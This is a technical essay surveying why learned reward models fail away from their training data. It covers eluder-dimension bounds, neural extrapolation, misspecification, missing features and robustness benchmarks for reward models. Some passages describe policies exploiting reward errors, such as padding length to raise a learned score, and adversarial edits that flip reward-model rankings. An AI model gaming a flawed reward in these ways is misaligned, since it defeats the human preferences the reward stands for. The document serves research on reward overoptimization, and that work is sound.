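The function equals 1 at u, is positive only in a small cap around u, and equals 0 at every vector more than 26° away. This cap covers 5% of the sphere in three dimensions, but only about one part in 70 million in 20 dimensions.

The condition u·φ > 0.9 is symmetric in u and φ, so each response lies in the caps of only one in 70 million possible centers u. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains at most 200,000 different responses, so it misses more than 99.7% of the caps, whichever responses we choose. If the true reward is positive only in one of the missed caps, a reward of zero everywhere fits the data equally well.

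Suppose the compared responses are spread evenly over the sphere and the target policy always returns u. The coefficient is √10, or about 3.2, for a linear reward and more than 5,900 for the neuron. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the coefficient, so the neuron requires over three million times as many as the linear reward. Pessimism doesn't help find the cap, though it does stop the policy from optimizing for one that doesn't exist.

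*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives this construction. It uses a sphere-packing argument to show that, for caps of this size in d dimensions, there are at least 5^(d/2) centers such that no center lies in another's cap. This lower bound is about 10 million for d = 20 and 9 × 10³⁴ for d = 100. We could learn the reward at all but one of these centers and still not know whether the reward at the last one is 0 or 1.

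### The eluder dimension

The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures how often this can happen. It is the length of the longest sequence of points in which, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε, each point is ε′-independent of the ones before it. A point is ε′-independent of earlier points if two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier points but differ by more than ε′ on the new one. Li and colleagues use a variant in which one of the two functions is always the true one. In the table, R bounds the size of the weights, and the formulas for the linear and generalized linear classes omit constant factors.

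| Class | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|
| A separate value for each of N responses | N |
| Linear in d features | d · log(R/ε) |
| Generalized linear, with slope between a and b | at most d · (b/a)² · log(Rb/ε) |
| One ReLU neuron with a threshold | at least (R/4ε)^(d/2) |
| Parities of d yes-or-no properties | at most d |

A generalized linear function applies an increasing curve to a weighted sum of features. If the slope of the curve is between a and b, with a > 0, two functions that nearly agree on the data must have nearly the same weighted sums there, and the linear argument still holds with an extra factor of (b/a)². The slope of a ReLU is zero for negative inputs, so two functions can agree on the data even if their weighted sums there are very different. This is why the data can fail to detect a reward that is nonzero only on a cap.

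With a linear reward, Bradley–Terry preference probabilities follow a generalized linear model. When reward differences can be as large as 6, the logistic function's largest slope, b, is about 100 times its smallest slope, a, so the factor (b/a)² is about 10,000.

Reward classes with a small eluder dimension need not be close to linear. One example is the class of parity rewards, which are 1 if a response has an even number of the properties on some unknown list and −1 otherwise. With 20 possible properties, this class has an eluder dimension of at most 20, but Li and colleagues show that expressing the same rewards as an increasing function of a weighted sum of features would take at least 1,023 features.

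### How far the worst case applies

The eluder dimension is based on the least helpful sequence of points, and a real dataset may be far more informative. Suppose readers object to responses once they reach some unknown length, between 1 and 1,000 words, or never object to length at all. If we test the lengths in order from 1 word up, each one might be the first that readers object to, so the eluder dimension is 1,000. But if readers always respond consistently, ten well-chosen tests are enough to find the answer, because each can rule out about half of the remaining possibilities.

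This reply does not work for the ReLU neuron. Li and colleagues also consider the star number, which requires each point to be independent of all the others, not just the earlier ones, so their order doesn't matter. The star number is 2 for a version of the length example, but for the ReLU neuron it has the same exponential lower bound as the eluder dimension.

Restricting the network does help. In *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Bastani and colleagues (2024) study an algorithm that chooses an input in each of T rounds and observes a noisy reward. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best input. When the reward function is a sum of k ReLU neurons, they prove a regret bound of order kd√T, ignoring logarithms. The √T growth matches what is achievable with linear rewards.

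The method first uses random inputs to estimate roughly where each neuron switches on. It then holds the on-off pattern fixed, which makes the reward linear in 2kd new features away from the switching boundaries, so it can use an algorithm for linear rewards. Among the earlier bounds the paper cites that need no extra assumption on the effective dimension, the best grows like T^(39/40) for 20 features. At that rate, halving the average loss per round would take about a trillion times as many rounds, compared with four times as many at the √T rate.

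The conditions exclude the kind of neuron that causes trouble, one active only on a small cap of the sphere, because neurons without thresholds are active on half of it. The neurons must also have weight vectors of length 1 that point in clearly different directions, and the network must add their outputs with equal weights. Even then, the theory requires at least k¹³d⁷ random rounds for k neurons and d features, ignoring constants and logarithms. For two neurons and ten features, that is about 80 billion. This is probably far higher than necessary, since 20 random rounds were enough to beat the alternatives in simulations. A fixed set of comparisons doesn't allow this kind of active exploration.

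For generalized linear classes, the large factor from the slope depends partly on which sequences the eluder dimension counts. In *Eluder dimension*, Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) prove that when error is measured by the excess log loss, the eluder dimension of a logistic model can grow exponentially with the allowed size of the weights. The exponent in their bound is divided by 4,300, so the bound grows noticeably only when the size of the weights and the number of features are both in the thousands. They then define a localized dimension, which counts only sequences on which the competing functions have a small total excess loss and are therefore hard to tell from the truth. This dimension is of order d times a logarithm, because the logistic curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval.

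In this regret bound, the exponential factor moves to a term that does not grow like the square root of the number of rounds. The algorithm has to get close to the truth before the better rate applies. The argument requires an activation function with positive slope everywhere, so it does not extend to ReLU neurons.

### What gradient descent does away from the data

All of these quantities depend on whether some function in the class fits the data but is wrong elsewhere. Training returns only one function, though, and gradient descent may never reach the bad ones. Xu and colleagues (2020) showed that along a straight line outward from the origin, a ReLU network's predictions approach a linear function beyond the training data. At distance t, their slope is within about 1/t of its final value.

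The proof covers two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is infinitely wide and training takes infinitely small steps. In experiments with networks of different depths and widths, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the data range had an R² above 0.99, and the predictions often became close to linear just outside that range.

A ReLU network can be right far from the data only if the true function, like the network, is close to linear along each line from the origin. The tested networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along every line from the origin, although its slope varies with direction.

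A made-up example shows how this could affect a learned reward. Let ℓ be the length of a response in hundreds of words and let the true reward be 6ℓ − ℓ², which peaks at 300 words. The compared responses all have at most 200 words, a range in which longer is better. If the learned reward continues with the slope it had at the edge of the data, it gives a 600-word response a score of 16, while the true reward is 0. As a policy writes longer responses, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward rises and then falls, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. More comparisons of short responses would not help, since they would only make the estimate of the slope at the edge more precise.

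Even when the true function is linear, the network can extrapolate with the wrong slopes unless the data cover every direction from the origin, which is the condition from Xu and colleagues described earlier. Data filling a cube centered on the origin meet this condition, unlike data filling a cube in which all the features are positive.

For nonlinear tasks, they suggest building the nonlinearity into the architecture or the inputs, so that the model only has to learn a linear function. In the length example, providing ℓ² as an input feature would do this. They had some success with graph neural networks on tasks such as finding shortest paths, where the architecture can take the minimum. For a reward model, the pretrained language model would have to provide the right nonlinear features, and this theory doesn't guarantee that it does.

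### Gradient directions without data

Guo, He and Morel (2026) give a more general account in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, based on a formula that Domingos published in 2020. For any differentiable model trained by gradient descent with very small steps, the change in the prediction at a new point is a sum over the training examples. Each example contributes in proportion to the slope of its loss and to the inner product of the gradients of the prediction with respect to the model's parameters at the new point and at that example. The path kernel is this inner product summed over all of training.

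For Bradley–Terry comparisons, the same calculation gives

change in r(y) = (1/n) · sum over comparisons of ∫ q · ∇r(y)·(∇r(y⁺) − ∇r(y⁻)) dt

where the prompt is left out for brevity, and q is the probability that the current model gives to the choice the person did not make. With a linear reward, ∇r(y) is simply φ(y), and the difference in brackets is the familiar feature difference between the preferred and the rejected response. A response whose features are at right angles to all these differences keeps its initial score forever. In a neural network, the gradient plays the part of the feature vector, but it changes as the network trains, so the directions that the data cover depend on the whole course of training.

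Guo and colleagues extend the formula to common optimizers, including stochastic gradient descent and Adam, where it holds for the average prediction up to an error that vanishes with the learning rate. They also prove that under squared loss, the error left after training settles lies close to the null space of the kernel, which contains the components of the target function that gradient steps cannot fit. The theorem assumes a smooth network and covers ReLU networks only between the points where neurons switch on or off. It also measures error under the training distribution, so the evidence for failure elsewhere comes mainly from their experiments.

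One experiment uses six ReLU neurons to fit the line y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. Each neuron switches on when x exceeds its threshold. When all six thresholds start at 1, every neuron receives gradients and the test error falls steadily. When one threshold starts at 2, that neuron is never active during training, so its parameters never change. But it switches on for test inputs above 2 and adds its untrained output to the prediction. If the other five neurons fit the line perfectly, the error at x is a·(x − 2), where a is the neuron's initial output weight.

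This is a one-dimensional version of the hidden cap. Fitting the data doesn't require a neuron that is active only where there are no data, but gradient descent doesn't remove one that was there at initialization. Guo and colleagues detect the problem by comparing matrix ranks. Adding the gradients at the test points to those at the training points raises the rank, so the test points use directions absent from training.

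This test is of limited use for large networks. When a model has more parameters than training examples, the gradient at a new input is almost always linearly independent of the training gradients, so the rank rises for nearly every input, including those the model handles well. The important quantities are the size of the uncovered part of the gradient and how much the true reward depends on that part.

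The image experiments are more suggestive than conclusive. Guo and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on ten printed images of each digit. It did fairly well on 0 to 5 and on 8, and poorly on the others. Accuracy was higher for digits whose printed and handwritten images had similar gradients. In another test, they trained only on the digits 0 to 4, and the gradients for 5 to 9 did not form separate clusters. But the training data had no labels for 5 to 9, so the network was never trained to separate them. None of the experiments involved a reward model or comparisons. With only ten kinds of digit, the link between similarity and accuracy could also have other causes, such as some printed shapes being easier to recognize.

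## When the features are slightly wrong

The guarantees for linear rewards assume realizability, meaning that the true reward is exactly linear in the features. With real features, it will at best be close to linear. A small misspecification causes little error on responses like those in the data, but the error can grow very large on responses far from them, and the confidence intervals used for pessimism don't include it.

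### A slightly curved reward

Suppose a single number t describes each response and the true reward is t − 0.05t². We fit a line by least squares to scores for responses with t spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With unlimited data, the line is 0.95t + 0.008. For t between 0 and 1, its error never exceeds 0.0083, less than a tenth of the noise in one score. At t = 20, the line predicts 19.0, but the true reward is 0.

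| Scores collected | Average prediction at t = 20 | 95% interval | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.0 | ± 1.3 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 19.0 | ± 0.13 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.0 | ± 0.013 | 0 |

The standard error of the line at t is 0.1/√n times the coverage coefficient √(1 + 12(t − ½)²). This coefficient is about 68 at t = 20. More data therefore narrow the interval around the wrong value. If t can be anything from 0 to 20, an algorithm that ranks responses by the lower end of the interval chooses t = 20 at all three sample sizes, although the best choice is t = 10, where the true reward is 5.

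If we add t² as a second feature, about 2,900 scores are enough to detect the curvature at two standard errors, and we have 10,000. With all of them, the 95% interval at t = 20 is roughly 0 ± 10. This interval contains the true value and is about 75 times as wide as the interval from the line, which was narrow because we assumed that the reward was linear.

The curvature is much harder to detect from comparisons. Between t = 0 and t = 1, it changes preference probabilities by at most about 0.3 percentage points, and detecting it at two standard errors would take about 600,000 random comparisons.

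### The best line depends on where the data lie

Ge and colleagues found that without realizability, even unlimited data can lead to the wrong weights for a new distribution. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024) explain in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* that this happens because the best parameters can then depend on the distribution of inputs. In the example, the best line has a slope of 0.95 for t between 0 and 1, and a slope of −0.95 for t between 19 and 20. A policy that has reached t = 19 by following the first line needs the second line, which would send it back toward smaller t.

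*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) interprets over-optimization as a result of the policy moving away from the responses used to fit the reward model. A reward model fitted to the reference policy's responses converges to the best approximation of the true reward on those responses. Once the policy has moved away from the reference policy, a different approximation would usually be better, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and optimization.

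Their remedy, which Ge and colleagues also studied, is to refit the reward model on the old comparisons, weighting each one by the product of its two responses' probability ratios. In experiments on summarization and chatbot data, refitting in a few stages gave better policies than standard methods. But the error bound is proportional to the largest weight. If each ratio were exp(25), the typical value reported for Anthropic's early run, the weight would be about 5 × 10²¹. Reweighting also can't help in the curvature example, because there are no scores near t = 20 to weight more heavily.

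### How much an approximation error can grow

How bad the error gets depends on whether the features are nearly right everywhere or only on the data. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study the first case, in which some linear function is within ε of the true reward for every response. A least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the observed scores. If misspecification shifts each score by at most ε, it shifts the prediction by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the coverage coefficient, so

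error from misspecification ≤ ε · (1 + coverage coefficient)

The sample size n does not appear in this bound. If the true reward in the curvature example had stayed within 0.0083 of some line all the way to t = 20, the fitted line could have been off by at most 0.57 there. But every line is off by at least 2.5 somewhere between 0 and 20. Data with values of t only up to 1 are not enough to tell these cases apart.

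If we can choose which responses to score, we can keep the coefficient below √(2d) for every response. Lattimore and colleagues show that about 4d·log log d scores are enough, or roughly 35,000 for 4,096 features. The error can still be 91 times ε, so an error of 0.01 in the features could produce an error of 0.9 in the scores.

It is hard to do much better in the worst case. A space of 4,096 dimensions contains about 780 million unit vectors whose pairwise dot products are all at most 0.2 in size. If each is the feature vector of a different response, and one response has a reward of 1 while the rest have 0, then using the best response's feature vector as the weights predicts every reward to within 0.2. But finding that response requires testing about half of the responses on average, even with noiseless scores. The general lower bound on the number of tests is ½exp((d − 1)ε²/(8δ²)), where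 δ is the permitted loss. This bound is exponential in d when δ is a fixed multiple of ε, and negligible once δ is around ε√d.

Dong and Yang (2023), in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, show that if only s of the d true weights are nonzero, the number of tests needed grows exponentially with s instead of d. Polynomially many tests are enough if an error of order sε is acceptable.

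This growth does not occur when the test responses come from the same distribution as the training data. The mean squared error is then of order d/n + ε². A learned reward function can therefore be highly accurate on held-out comparisons and still have large errors on the responses that an optimizer finds.

### Removing the growth requires a probability ratio

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a better fitting method could avoid the growth. They consider any finite class of N functions, one of which is within ε of the truth everywhere. The test distribution may be anything whose probability ratio to the training distribution is at most C. With probability at least 1 − δ, ordinary least squares has a mean squared test error of at most a constant times

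C·ε² + C·log(N/δ)/n

Only the second term vanishes as n grows. A class of two functions shows that the error described by the first term can occur. Let ε = 0.05 and C = 100. One function is wrong by 0.05 everywhere. The other is right on 99% of the data and wrong by 0.5 on the remaining 1%. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0025 on the data, so the slightest change can make least squares choose the second. If the test distribution lies entirely within that 1%, the second function's squared error is 0.25, or C·ε², while the first function's is still 0.0025.

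Their method, disagreement-based regression, compares each candidate with every rival, but only on inputs where their predictions differ by at least 3ε. It then picks the candidate that does best against its toughest rival. In the example, the two functions differ by only 0.05 on 99% of the data, so the method ignores those inputs. On the remaining 1%, the first function is clearly better, and the method chooses it. In general, the squared test error is at most

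17ε² + constant · C·log(N/δ)/n

The factor C no longer appears in the misspecification term but remains in the statistical one, so the repaired guarantee still requires a finite probability ratio. With a typical ratio of 7 × 10¹⁰, the required number of examples is too large to collect, and if the policy can produce a response that has zero probability in the data, the bound is infinite. The method also has no known efficient implementation, and its theory covers observed scores but not comparisons.

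The guarantee requires one function in the class to be close to the truth everywhere. Amortila and colleagues show that if the best function is close only on average over the training data, no method restricted to functions in the class can avoid the growth. In the extreme case, the class contains only the second function from the example, so any such method must choose it.

Feature-space coverage alone doesn't prevent the growth either. Citing lower bounds by Lattimore and colleagues and others, Amortila and colleagues conclude that an error of order ε times the square root of the relative condition number is unavoidable with only this coverage. These bounds apply to methods that use a feasible number of samples. We therefore can't have both advantages, because feature-space coverage allows scores for unseen responses but multiplies the misspecification, while the method that prevents this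 needs response-space coverage.

The multiplication may be tolerable if the features are nearly right everywhere. In the earlier Gaussian model, a policy 25 nats from the reference policy had a coverage coefficient of 5, so a uniform misspecification of 0.05 would lower the reward by a few tenths of a unit. But the loss has no such limit if the features are nearly right only on the data, as in the curvature example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, lists the growth of reward errors under optimization among the field's most important open problems.

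### Features that are missing

A feature map may also leave out something people care about. Suppose two legal answers have the same feature vector, but one cites a real case and the other an invented one. Their feature difference z is zero, so any linear reward gives them equal scores, and the coverage coefficient of the difference is also zero. According to the theory, we can then be certain that the answers are equally good, even though people care whether the cited case is real.

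Comparing the two answers directly doesn't change this. Even if 95% of people prefer the real citation, each comparison adds a zero matrix to the sum that defines Σ and doesn't move the weights. No covariance computed from the feature vectors can therefore reveal the misfit. The model predicts 50% instead of 95%, but we would notice this only if the data contained enough such pairs and we looked at them separately.

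Missing features also distort the weights of the features that remain. Let the true reward be h − 0.2ℓ, where h is accuracy and ℓ is length, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. If their correlation in the data is 0.8 and the feature map contains only length, a least-squares fit gives length a weight of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Adding five units of padding then raises the learned reward by 3 and lowers the true reward by 1.

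If both features were included, the small eigenvalue of their covariance matrix, 0.2, would reveal that they are correlated. With length alone, the variance is 1, which doesn't show the correlation. If the omitted feature is the only source of noise, 10,000 scores give the weight a standard error of 0.006, so the estimate looks precise even though its sign is wrong.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the same problem with a learned reward αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true acceptability of a response and s is a spurious feature that raised scores in the preference data. If the relation between q and s changes in deployment, optimization can favor responses with high s and low q. The paper gives an example with two outcomes in which the reward predicts well in training but optimizing it lowers the true acceptance rate.

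### Features learned from the same comparisons

Zhu and colleagues hold the feature map φ fixed to simplify the analysis, though they acknowledge in a footnote that it could be trained further in InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model trained with human feedback. Their ellipsoid contains the weight vectors that fit the comparisons with this φ, but doesn't account for other feature maps that would also fit them. If no weighting of the learned features gives the true reward, the ellipsoid cannot contain that reward, however many comparisons are collected.

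In the curvature example, suppose one network learns the feature t and another learns t − 0.05t². With 10,000 scores, both fit well. At t = 20, the last-layer interval is 19.0 ± 0.13 for the first network and 0 ± 0.004 for the second. Neither interval includes uncertainty about which feature is right.

Training can also remove the feature variation that would widen the interval. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues, 2020) studied networks whose features are learned first and then held fixed while a Bayesian method estimates the uncertainty in the last layer. When training penalized large weights, the learned features hardly varied in gaps between the data, because such variation would have increased the penalty without improving the fit. The model was then nearly as certain in the gaps as on the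 data. Without the penalty, the features varied there for some random starting points, but not for most. The likelihood of test data could not identify the better features, because it was almost the same whether or not the model was uncertain in the gap.

These were regression problems with small networks, but features learned from comparisons may have a similar weakness, because fitting a reward function to comparisons is a classification problem. *BaCOUn* (2020) found that features trained for classification can represent different boundaries between the classes, but not a boundary that surrounds the data. A Bayesian last layer built on these features therefore can't represent uncertainty about inputs far from all the classes.

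*RewardUQ* (2026) tested last-layer uncertainty in current reward models. One of its methods freezes a language model, fits a linear layer to the comparisons and computes uncertainty from the sum of zzᵀ, much as in the theory of Zhu and colleagues. The results depended heavily on which model supplied the features. With features from general-purpose Qwen 3 models, methods with frozen features did worse than methods that also trained the rest of the network. With features from Skywork reward models, the linear method ranked first in most settings.

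Those better features came from training on about 26 million preference pairs, while the datasets for the last layer had 62,000 to 273,000. The uncertainty estimate reflects only the last-layer data, so the interval doesn't account for any systematic error in the features learned from the larger dataset. *RewardUQ* also measured accuracy and calibration on a fixed benchmark, not on the responses of a policy optimized against the reward.

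Training several reward models is another way to look for uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten models with the same foundation on the same preference data. The variance of the ten scores for a response ranged from 3 to 14, with a median above 3, so the typical standard deviation was nearly 2. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, since the models can differ in the free constant for each prompt. For this reason, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty to keep scores near zero. But models that share a foundation can also all miss the same feature and agree on the wrong score.

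### The right coordinates for a sine wave

A point that is far from the data in the raw inputs may be close to it in the right features. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network on sin(x) for x between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. They then gave an identical network the inputs (sin x, cos x) instead of x.

| Input to the network | Error in the training range | Error outside it |
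|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| (sin x, cos x) | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The second network receives each x as a point on a circle. Since x and x + 2π map to the same point, every test input has the same features as some training input. Extrapolation in x becomes interpolation on the circle, and a coverage coefficient computed from these features would be no larger for the test inputs than for the training inputs.

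Choosing the circular features required knowing that the function was periodic. The degree-nine Taylor polynomial for sine stays within 0.007 of sin(x) between −π and π, but at 3π the polynomial is about 796 and the sine is 0. If the true function were this polynomial, the circular features would still fit well inside the training range but give an error of nearly 100% outside it.

Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method can choose between two such candidates. Let g be their root-mean-square difference on the training range, σ the noise in each observation, n the number of observations and Φ the standard normal distribution function. For at least one of the two candidates, the probability of identifying it correctly when it is the truth is at most

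Φ(√n · g/(2σ))

In the curvature example, g is 0.0037 and σ is 0.1. The limit is 57% for 100 scores, little better than a coin toss, and 97% for 10,000. The data can therefore sometimes help identify the right features, and without noise, as in the sine experiment, they could in principle identify them conclusively. Standard model selection can still fail. Aguilar and colleagues used cross-validation to choose among four feature maps for the sine function, and it selected the right one in 81% of 300 trials and a polynomial in the rest.

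Features that are partly right can be worse than the raw inputs. In a problem with four interacting periodic inputs, using the circular map for only some of them gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60 outside the training range, compared with 0.35 with no map. In a related test, a map with its frequency off by 10% fitted the training range better than the exact map did, but its error outside that range was about 30 times as large as the exact map's.

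Good predictions also require a suitable model on top of the right features. Kepler's third law becomes linear when we take logarithms of a planet's orbital period, its distance from its star and the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to 1,881 planets close to their stars and predicted the periods of 481 planets farther from theirs. A linear fit to the logarithms had an error of 3.8%, while a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 61%. This favors a linear last layer for reward models, provided the reward is linear in the features below it.

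Pretraining can supply useful coordinates without anyone specifying them. Given the raw values, TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, continued the sine wave with an error of 8.9%. However, it continued the polynomial as a sine wave too, with an error of almost 100%. A language model's features might likewise reflect a good guess about what people value, but a good fit to the comparisons doesn't confirm that the guess holds outside them.

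Data just outside the training range are much more informative. When Aguilar and colleagues chose the feature map by its error on a strip beyond the boundary, they picked the right one in every trial. In the curvature example, the line's error is at most 0.008 up to t = 1 but 0.31 at t = 3. The average of ten scores at t = 3 would have a standard error of 0.03, which is small enough to reveal the curvature. For a reward model, the equivalent would be to collect comparisons from a slightly optimized policy and check the model's predictions on them before optimizing further.

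## How neural reward models generalize to new wording and new domains

In a neural reward model, the features are the hidden representation that a language model computes from a prompt and response. If these features suit extrapolation, two responses to the same prompt should have similar representations when they are similar in quality, even if they share few words, and different representations when they differ in quality. A linear score fitted to some responses should then rank others correctly. Most experiments report ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher, for which random guessing gives 50%.

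### Explicit and implicit reward models

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of getting a reward from the same language model. An explicit reward model scores the hidden representation of the whole response, while an implicit reward model, the kind that DPO trains, gives a score that depends on the probability of each token.

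The researchers trained both kinds from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three random seeds each. They updated all the parameters, training on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat responses rated by AI. Both kinds ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly.

Each model was then tested on seven sets of about 200 pairs. Three sets contained UltraFeedback test responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased, translated into French, or translated into Spanish. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning. The other four sets contained mathematics and code, mostly from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. In the table, a win is an accuracy more than 1 point higher, and wins are counted over the 18 combinations of language model and seed.

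| Test set | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit wins | Ties | Implicit wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| RewardBench math | 51.3% | 73.7% | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 7 | 4 | 7 |
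| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0 | 5 | 13 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust than explicit ones to changes of wording. They count the ordinary test set as one such change, since its responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. Most of the gap between the two kinds of model was already present on that set, where implicit models scored about 35 points lower than on the training pairs and explicit models about 24 points lower. The further drops in the table don't by themselves show that implicit models are less robust. Paraphrasing lowered both kinds' scores by 6 to 7 points, and translation lowered the explicit models' scores more (9 to 11 points, against about 3).

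The contrast was sharper in a second round of training, which used 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, a set of mathematics solutions. The explicit and implicit models both reached 97% on held-out pairs from that set. On RewardBench's math pairs, which the researchers treat as the same task in different wording, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%.

### Why wording matters more to implicit models

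To explain the gap, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a comparison changes the score of some other response ȳ. Their analysis holds the hidden representations fixed and updates only the last layer. For an explicit model, the change is

η · q · h(ȳ)·(h(y⁺) − h(y⁻))

where h is the hidden representation, η is the learning rate and q, as in the path-kernel formula, is the probability of the choice the person did not make. The words of ȳ matter only through h, so a paraphrase with nearly the same representation gains nearly the same amount.

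For an implicit model, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in ȳ with a token in y⁺, minus the same sum for y⁻. Each term multiplies the inner product of the hidden representations just before the two tokens by a coefficient:

(1 if the tokens are identical, otherwise 0) − p₁ − p₂ + s

Here p₁ and p₂ are each token's probability in the other token's context, and s is the sum, over the vocabulary, of the products of the two contexts' next-token probabilities. Suppose both contexts give "yes" and "sure" a probability of ½ each. Pairing "yes" with "yes" gives 1 − ½ − ½ + ½ = ½, but pairing "yes" with "sure" gives 0 − ½ − ½ + ½ = −½. If the contexts have similar representations, rewarding "yes" in one therefore lowers the score of "sure" in the other, because the probabilities in each context must sum to 1.

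A small experiment produced this reversal. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Every preferred response agreed, using words such as "yes", and every rejected one disagreed, using words such as "never". The test responses replaced these with words such as "certainly" and "nope". Explicit models ranked all of them correctly, but implicit models, which were perfect on the original wording, ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing.

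The researchers also proved a theorem for the simplest case, in which every response is a single token and the hidden representations are fixed. An implicit model has a separate weight vector for each token in the vocabulary, and training on a comparison changes only the vectors of the two tokens compared, so the vectors of tokens that appear in no comparison never change. The learned reward difference between two such tokens stays at zero, and accuracy on them is exactly 50%, regardless of how long training lasts or how good the representations are.

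The implicit model acts like a table with an independent row for each token, although what it learns about a token can carry over to new prompts.

For explicit models, the theorem's guarantee depends on u*, the shortest weight vector that scores the preferred response at least 1 higher than the rejected one in every training pair. This vector depends on the training pairs and on how the language model arranges its representations. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every unseen pair that u* ranks correctly.

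Razin and colleagues checked this condition in the agreement experiment, using the language models from before reward training. u* ranked all the reworded pairs correctly with instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them with base models. This is direct evidence of suitable features, though the task had a single relevant property and only four original wordings on each side.

Another explanation for the gap is that an implicit model has to learn to write good responses, while an explicit one only has to recognize them. A test of this explanation used Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a graph that visit every vertex once and are hard to find but easy to check. Implicit models never generated a correct cycle, but they recognized correct cycles in new graphs with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than explicit models.

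### New subject matter

Explicit models had no advantage in new domains. After training on chat, they averaged 62.1% on the three math and code sets, against 72.0% for implicit models. After training on mathematics, both kinds scored between 43% and 49% on the chat sets, so models that ranked math solutions almost perfectly were useless for judging conversation. The math-trained implicit models again did better on code, with 74.0% against 60.4%. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

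A reward model trained on mathematics could fail on chat for two reasons. The feature differences between good and bad chat responses may lie outside the span of the differences between right and wrong solutions, or the true reward may be a different function of the features in each domain. More mathematics comparisons would fix neither problem. Fitting one linear score to both domains could help distinguish these causes. If it ranks held-out pairs from both domains well, the model failed because the mathematics data lacked coverage.

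Leading reward models are trained on far broader data than 1,000 or 2,000 pairs from one domain, but broader training does not eliminate failures on new domains. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested existing reward models on 1,000 pairs of responses from educational applications, in which subject teachers had chosen the better response. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 56.5% on these pairs and 71.5% on RewardBench 2, where most items require picking the best of four responses and guessing would give about 25%. Teachers may disagree about which response is better, which would lower the best achievable score on the educational pairs.

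### Edits that should not change the ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of edit to the prompts and responses in RewardBench. Each edit preserves the meaning or at least the correct ranking. Some imitate ordinary noise, such as paraphrases, typos and speech recognition errors. Others are artificial, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Still others are deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of correct code.

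All ten leading reward models lost accuracy, and some did worse than guessing on the more adversarial edits. Their ranking also changed. Of the seven that output a score directly, the one most accurate on the original data lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits.

An explicit reward model's score is linear in the hidden representation, so an edit that added the same vector to both responses' representations would change their scores equally and preserve their ranking. If an edit reverses the ranking, it must have moved the two representations by different amounts along the direction that determines the score.

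Formatting can greatly affect a reward model's accuracy. In RewardBench's math pairs, every correct solution has its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one has it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. Razin and colleagues took their RewardBench math test from the same pairs, so formatting may partly explain the scores of both explicit models trained on mathematics (98.8%) and implicit models trained on chat (73.7%).

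Paraphrases did less damage than most other edits. In a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained, paraphrasing lowered scores on chat and reasoning by 5 to 7 points, while the other edits lowered them by 16 to 22. But on safety prompts, paraphrasing lowered scores by 12 points and the other edits by 9. Overall, representations seem to be less affected by rewording than by unusual formatting.

The researchers then added a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. The resulting model was more robust even to edits that it had never seen in training:

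| RewardBench category | Standard, original text | Standard, edited text | With penalty, original text | With penalty, edited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
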